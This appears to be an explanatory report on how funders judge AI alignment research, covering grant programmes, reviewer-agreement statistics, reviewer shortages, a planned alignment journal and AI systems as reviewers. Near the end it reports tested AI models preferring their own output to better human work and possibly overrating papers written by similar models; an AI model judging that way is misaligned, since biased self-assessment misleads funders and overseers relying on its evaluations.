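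Grantees must also report on milestones and submit a final report, which the Alignment Project's team checks against the agreed results. This check guards against the relabelling of existing work, which had worried Open Philanthropy after the Future of Life Institute's competition. It is less useful for judging whether the agreed results were valuable.

In February, UK AISI said applications for the next round would open in summer 2026. It later said on the project's website, *The Alignment Project*, that applications were closed and that a similar programme in 2026 was unlikely, although it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason there for the change.

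### Judging proposals instead of agendas

The methods differ most in what they ask people to judge:

| Method | What people judge | Who judges | How the judgements are combined | Who decides | What the funder publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 review of MIRI | Five recent results, as evidence about an agenda | Outside academics, four advisers and a staff member | Discussion at a day-long meeting | Open Philanthropy's staff | Nine of 17 reviews, without saying who wrote which |
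| S-process | Organisations and projects | Invited recommenders | Software uses their value curves and the funder's trust in them | The funder | Amounts from each group, and the names of recommenders who agree |
| Carlsmith reviews | The funder's own argument | 13 invited reviewers, then superforecasters | Separate estimates, then a median for the superforecasters | Each reader, as no grant was at stake | Most reviews, with probabilities |
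| ARIA | Proposals | The director and internal and external experts | Discussion, without averaging scores | The director recommends and the chief executive approves | Selection rules and funded projects |
| Coefficient Giving's 2025 call | Proposals | Mainly in-house grantmakers | Staff investigation | Coefficient Giving | No technical reviews found |
| Alignment Project | Short applications, then full proposals | Expert reviewers and a moderation board | Scores on set criteria, then moderation | AISI and its partners | Criteria, totals and winners |

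The three calls for proposals made relevance much easier for reviewers to assess. ARIA, Coefficient Giving and AISI each decided which problems mattered before inviting applications, so a reviewer mainly had to judge whether a proposal addressed those problems and whether the team could do the work. The advisers who judged MIRI's relevance in 2016 had no such list of priorities.

This is a sensible way to handle hundreds of applications, but it leaves the funder's priorities largely untested. If the priorities are wrong, even careful reviewers will choose the best proposals for solving the wrong problems. ARIA's change of direction shows how much can depend on the choice of priorities. Its £18 million competition ended without a winner, and would have done so even if the reviewers had ranked every applicant perfectly.

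Since 2016, no funder appears to have published an expert review of a whole alignment agenda comparable to the review of MIRI. There is none in the S-process announcements of 2019, 2024 and 2025; ARIA's selection rules, programme updates and revised plan; the Alignment Project's guidance and results; or Open Philanthropy's pages on its later grants to MIRI. Funders may have commissioned confidential reviews. Dewey's 2017 assessment of HRAD covered an agenda in depth, but he worked for the funder and was giving his own opinion. Rice and Manheim compared the arguments for HRAD in 2022, but did not review its mathematics for a funder.

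## How reliable expert judgements of research are, and who is left to make them

In 2016 the two outside reviewers of *Asymptotic Convergence* gave very different estimates of how hard its results were to derive. Such disagreement is common in science. Researchers have measured it by giving several reviewers the same grant application or conference paper. They have also checked whether the work reviewers preferred turned out better.

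### Measuring agreement

Suppose two committees judge the same 100 papers and each accepts 20:

| | Second committee accepts | Second committee rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First committee accepts | 10 | 10 |
| First committee rejects | 10 | 70 |

They agree on 80 papers, which sounds like a lot. But if each had picked 20 papers at random, they would on average both have accepted 4 and both rejected 64, and so agreed on 68. Inter-rater agreement usually means agreement beyond chance. One common measure, Cohen's kappa, divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

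(80 − 68) ÷ (100 − 68) = 0.375

The score is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for random choices. In this example, the second committee had a 50% chance of accepting a paper that the first had accepted.

When reviewers give scores, researchers usually estimate reliability instead. This is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the applications, as opposed to differences between reviewers or chance. Averaging several independent reviews raises it. If one review has reliability r, the average of k reviews has reliability

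k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

### Several reviewers for the same grant application

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) usually assigns about three reviewers to an application before a panel discusses it. *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018) replicated this process with 43 reviewers and 25 applications. It found no agreement about the applications' quality, and the outcome seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the proposed research. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, each reviewer was consistent, but different reviewers converted the same number of weaknesses into different scores.

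Discussion brought reviewers on the same panel closer to agreement, but different panels still did not agree with each other. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is also 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Alpha was 0.08 for individual reviewers and rose to 0.67 within panels after discussion. Between panels it was −0.05, slightly worse than chance.

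The finding of no agreement has a weakness, because all of Pier's applications were good enough to win funding eventually. When applications are nearly equal in quality, even small differences between reviewers will decide their order. *Local versus global inter-rater reliability for evaluating the internal validity*, by Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, showed this with 72 biomedical applications, each with three reviewers. The reliability of a single review was 0.37 across the whole set, but estimates based on only the best applications were low, and sometimes exactly zero.

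For *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019) had 412 scientists review 48 NIH applications, with about 26 reviewers for each. Half of these applications had been rejected at first and were funded only after revision. The combined ratings of three reviewers had a reliability of about 0.2. Reaching 0.5 would take 12 reviewers, or at least 17 for ratings of an application's significance. Reviewers agreed most about the applicant, possibly because they could count past grants and publications.

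The largest recent study, the Norwegian *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), covers 134,991 reviews from four funders. Subject experts disagreed about 15% more than general panel members, although the researchers had expected them to agree more. The experts may have noticed more points on which informed people differ, or they may have received the hardest applications. Reviewers required to examine an application in depth disagreed about 6% less. Stable habits such as harshness explained only 3% of the variation in disagreement, so replacing harsh reviewers would do little to reduce it.

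The formula puts the three sets of applications on a common scale. A reliability of 0.75 is a common standard for "good".

| Applications | One review | Two reviews | Reviews needed for 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH (Forscher and colleagues) | 0.08 | 0.14 | 36 |
| Norwegian funders (Hesselberg and colleagues) | 0.18 to 0.29 | 0.31 to 0.45 | 8 to 14 |
| Biomedical programme (Erosheva and colleagues) | 0.37 | 0.54 | 6 |

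Open Philanthropy had at most two outside reviews of any MIRI paper. If those reviews were about as reliable as these, two other specialists could easily have reached a different verdict on a given paper.

### Whether scores predict results

Reviewers can also agree and be wrong, so researchers have compared scores with what the funded projects produced. Danielle Li and Leila Agha studied 137,215 grants that the NIH made between 1980 and 2008. Their 2015 paper, available in Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?*, compares grants from the same year and panel, and adjusts for the applicant's publications, earlier grants, experience and institution. Even so, grants that scored one standard deviation worse had about 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications. The reviewers had therefore noticed something that was not in the applicants' CVs.

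Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the 102,740 grants with scores in the best 20 percentiles, because the NIH by then rarely funded anything outside that range. Among these grants, scores explained only about 1% of the variation in productivity. If the NIH had funded half of these projects by score, a project in the more-cited half would have had a 58% chance of a grant, against 50% in a lottery. They suggested that reviewers could identify the top fifth of applications, and the NIH could then choose among them at random or by its own priorities.

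The two analyses are compatible. The average grant in Li and Agha's sample led to 291 citations, so a 15% difference is about 44 citations, compared with a standard deviation of 574. An average difference this small is useful to a funder that makes thousands of grants, but of little use to a funder deciding about one institute.

Li and Agha also found that the roughly 1% of grants that NIH staff had funded despite very poor scores did better than those scores suggested. This somewhat supports letting a funder's staff overrule reviewers, though NIH staff did so rarely and may have done so only in unusually clear cases.

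### Two committees for the same conference papers

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice had two independent committees judge the same submissions. The committees disagreed on 25.9% of the papers in 2014 and on 23% of 882 papers in 2021. *The Review Lottery* (2026) uses the 2014 figure to test its simulations. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* that about half the list of accepted papers would change if the conference ran its review again. They also thought that a more selective conference would be more arbitrary.

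Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, attributed half of the variation in the 2014 scores to reviewers' subjective opinions and found no correlation between accepted papers' scores and their citations seven years later. *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021) gives the correlation as 0.05 for accepted papers and 0.22 for rejected ones, and suggests that the figure for accepted papers was so low because their scores covered a narrow range.

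Reviewers seem to recognise weak work more easily than the best work. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81% to 82% of the poorer applications, but only 33% to 35% of the top ones. Greater expertise made no difference. Part of the gap in agreement arises because reviewers who turn down most applications will often agree on the poor ones by chance.

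Reviews at ICLR, another leading machine learning conference, have become less informative since 2023. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, estimated that the correlation between two first-round reviews of the same paper fell from 0.27 for the 2023 conference to 0.19 for 2027. Over the same period, the number of reviewed papers rose from 4,833 to 40,458. Through 2025, reviewers of the same paper disagreed no more than before, but fewer papers stood out, so the same amount of disagreement made the remaining differences between papers harder to detect.

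Arbuzov and his co-authors then simulated each conference, defining a paper's quality as what its reviewers' opinions have in common. In the simulations, a paper in the top tenth had a 13% chance of rejection in 2023 and a 25% chance in 2027. Much of the decline in reliability in the final year came from using fewer reviews per paper and a coarser scoring scale.

At ICLR 2025, the correlation between two reviews of a paper rose from 0.15 to 0.33 after authors had replied and reviewers had discussed the paper. When researchers simulated similar score changes without any new information about the papers, the reviewers agreed more but chose worse papers. Real replies can correct a reviewer's mistakes, so the actual effect may have been better. At NeurIPS 2021, however, the correlation between two committees' average scores for the same papers barely rose, from 0.575 before discussion to 0.586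 after it.

### From single papers to an agenda

These results apply fairly directly to the question about progress that Open Philanthropy asked its outside academics. One or two opinions about a theorem's novelty or difficulty are weak evidence, even from well-chosen reviewers. Open Philanthropy was right to collect written reviews before its advisers met for a day, because agreement at a meeting may come from participants influencing one another.

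Pooling reviews of different papers could help. If each of the seven external reviews independently assessed the general standard of MIRI's work, and was as reliable as the Norwegian reviews, their combined reliability would be about 0.6 to 0.7. That would be respectable if the papers represented the agenda, but six of the seven reviews were of papers on logical uncertainty.

The studies provide much less evidence about relevance. Measuring reliability means comparing differences between applications with differences between reviewers, which requires many similar applications, and nobody had a few dozen agendas like MIRI's. Researchers can also check how well reviewers of grants and papers predicted citations, which appear within several years. But an alignment agenda aims at an outcome that may come only once and decades later, too late to help a funder choose its reviewers.

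Citations are a poor measure of whether research makes AI systems safer. They measure other researchers' interest, and a small field can neglect useful work or take up work that never improves safety. Even so, reviewers who can barely predict which good applications will be cited are unlikely to be much better at predicting usefulness over decades. Coarser judgements may be more reliable. For example, the advisers did not have to rank similar proposals to judge that MIRI's theoretical work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI soon.

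### Too few people to review

Even large fields are short of reviewers, which makes it hard to improve reliability by adding more. Arbuzov and colleagues estimated that the first round of reviews for ICLR 2027 had taken 188 working years by early November 2026. Giving each paper as many reviews as in the previous year would take about 50 more working years. In their simulation, the extra reviews would raise the share of accepted papers that deserved acceptance only from 58.5% to 60.8%.

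Alignment funders have far fewer people to ask. In May 2026 Coefficient Giving expected to make about $1 billion in AI grants that year with money from Good Ventures, and was also advising dozens of other funders. It thought a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. It often hired fewer people than planned, and said that having one fewer grantmaker usually left millions of dollars unspent for another year. It extended the deadline for that hiring round because too few people had applied.

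One commenter, who had served as a recommender in the S-process, doubted that the work needed to be so slow, since recommenders with no special experience spent a month or two investigating and then directed millions of dollars. The commenter argued that Coefficient Giving could do the same if this worked, and that the S-process should stop if it did not. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker answered that new staff would mostly work on strategy and on starting new projects, which takes much longer than judging applications. Coefficient Giving had closed a call for proposals to make time for this.

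The shortage therefore depends partly on what the funder wants its grantmakers to do. But it also means that a study like Dewey's takes up time that a grantmaker could spend on many other grants. Dewey spent 100 hours on MIRI's agenda, about a twentieth of a working year. A grantmaker who directs $30 million a year would direct $1.5 million in that time, as much as the largest annual grant that Open Philanthropy considered for MIRI in 2016.

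FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, has limited its applicants instead. It had $12 million from Open Philanthropy to give to academics and independent researchers. FAR.AI says on its web page *Grantmaking* that it can consider only people nominated by experts with a strong track record, because its evaluation capacity is limited. It plans to open public calls later. Nomination saves time, but a researcher with an unfamiliar idea must first know someone whose opinion FAR.AI trusts.

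### A journal for alignment research

A planned journal, *Alignment*, would pay for reviews that any funder could use. Its managing editors are Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, and its advisers include Marcus Hutter, who devised AIXI. According to its announcement, *An Alignment Journal*, the journal will at first favour theoretical work, including the theory of agents, that needs closer checking than a blog post gets but does not suit machine learning conferences. MIRI had this difficulty in 2015, when referees found the motivation for its work too strange.

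The Alignment journal plans to look for reviewers across the whole research community. Authors could suggest reviewers, and researchers could nominate themselves or others after seeing a public notice of a submission. Editors are also testing using AI to recommend reviewers. Reviewers would probably earn $500 to $2,000 per paper. Under one possible scale, a reviewer of a 20-page paper would earn $600 for an ordinary review delivered a week early, or $1,500 for an excellent review delivered two weeks early with a "reviewer abstract", a public guide to the paper's strengths, weaknesses and likely readers.

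The organisers tried a simpler version for the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 conference, for about $850 per paper. They had feared quarrels between authors and reviewers over the abstracts, but there were very few. When they described the trial, they had not yet paid the reviewers or asked for their views, so it is weak evidence on whether payment improves reviews. Some government employees, including most at UK AISI, could not accept payment.

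A funder would learn much more from a reviewer abstract than from a bare acceptance. But the journal would publish these abstracts only for accepted papers, and would not normally reveal how reviewers had judged the rest. Its organisers plan to have reviewers judge whether a paper is sound and deepens understanding, because they doubt that anyone can confidently assess long-term impact. Its reviews could therefore help funders judge progress, but funders would still have to judge relevance themselves. The journal was still forthcoming in August 2026.

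### AI systems as reviewers

Conferences have begun to use AI in reviewing while leaving decisions to people. In a randomised trial, the organisers of ICLR 2025 had an AI system comment on more than 20,000 reviews, and about a quarter of the reviewers who received comments revised their reviews. For its 2026 conference, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence added an AI-written review, without a score, to the human reviews.

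*APRES* (2026) repeats the NeurIPS experiment with committees of language models and finds that they often agree more than the human committees did. But some of those comparisons were between two runs of the same model. Both runs share the model's mistakes, so averaging them does not help as much as the formula for independent reviewers predicts. Models from different families agreed less, and in some cases less than a random baseline.

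Matching human reviewers is also a modest standard, because they often disagree with each other. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) uses the agreement between independent reviewers of 26,731 conference submissions as its reference. A system could reach that level of agreement and still be a poor judge of research.

Epoch AI, a research group, has tested AI models on its own work, which includes planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the leading models averaged 65% against the standard Epoch expects of its staff. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported an average of 82% for Claude Fable 5.2, but none of the six models tested fully met the standard on any task. On research tasks they struggled to pick out the key findings, and they preferred their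 own output to better human work.

This suggests dividing the work of a review. A funder can use an AI system's list of checkable faults, such as gaps in a proof and missing references like the ones the external reviewers found in 2016, without trusting its judgement of how valuable the research is. The Alignment journal's organisers hope to use AI in this way, and mention a specialised service that takes about half an hour and costs $30 to $50 per paper.

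The models were bad at picking out what matters, which is necessary for judging an agenda's significance. Their bias towards their own work would also become a bigger problem as AI systems write more alignment research, because a model might overrate papers that it or a similar model had written. Newer models may have neither fault, but funders would have trouble confirming this for whole agendas, because very few have a known outcome and a model's training data may already include the outcomes of old ones.
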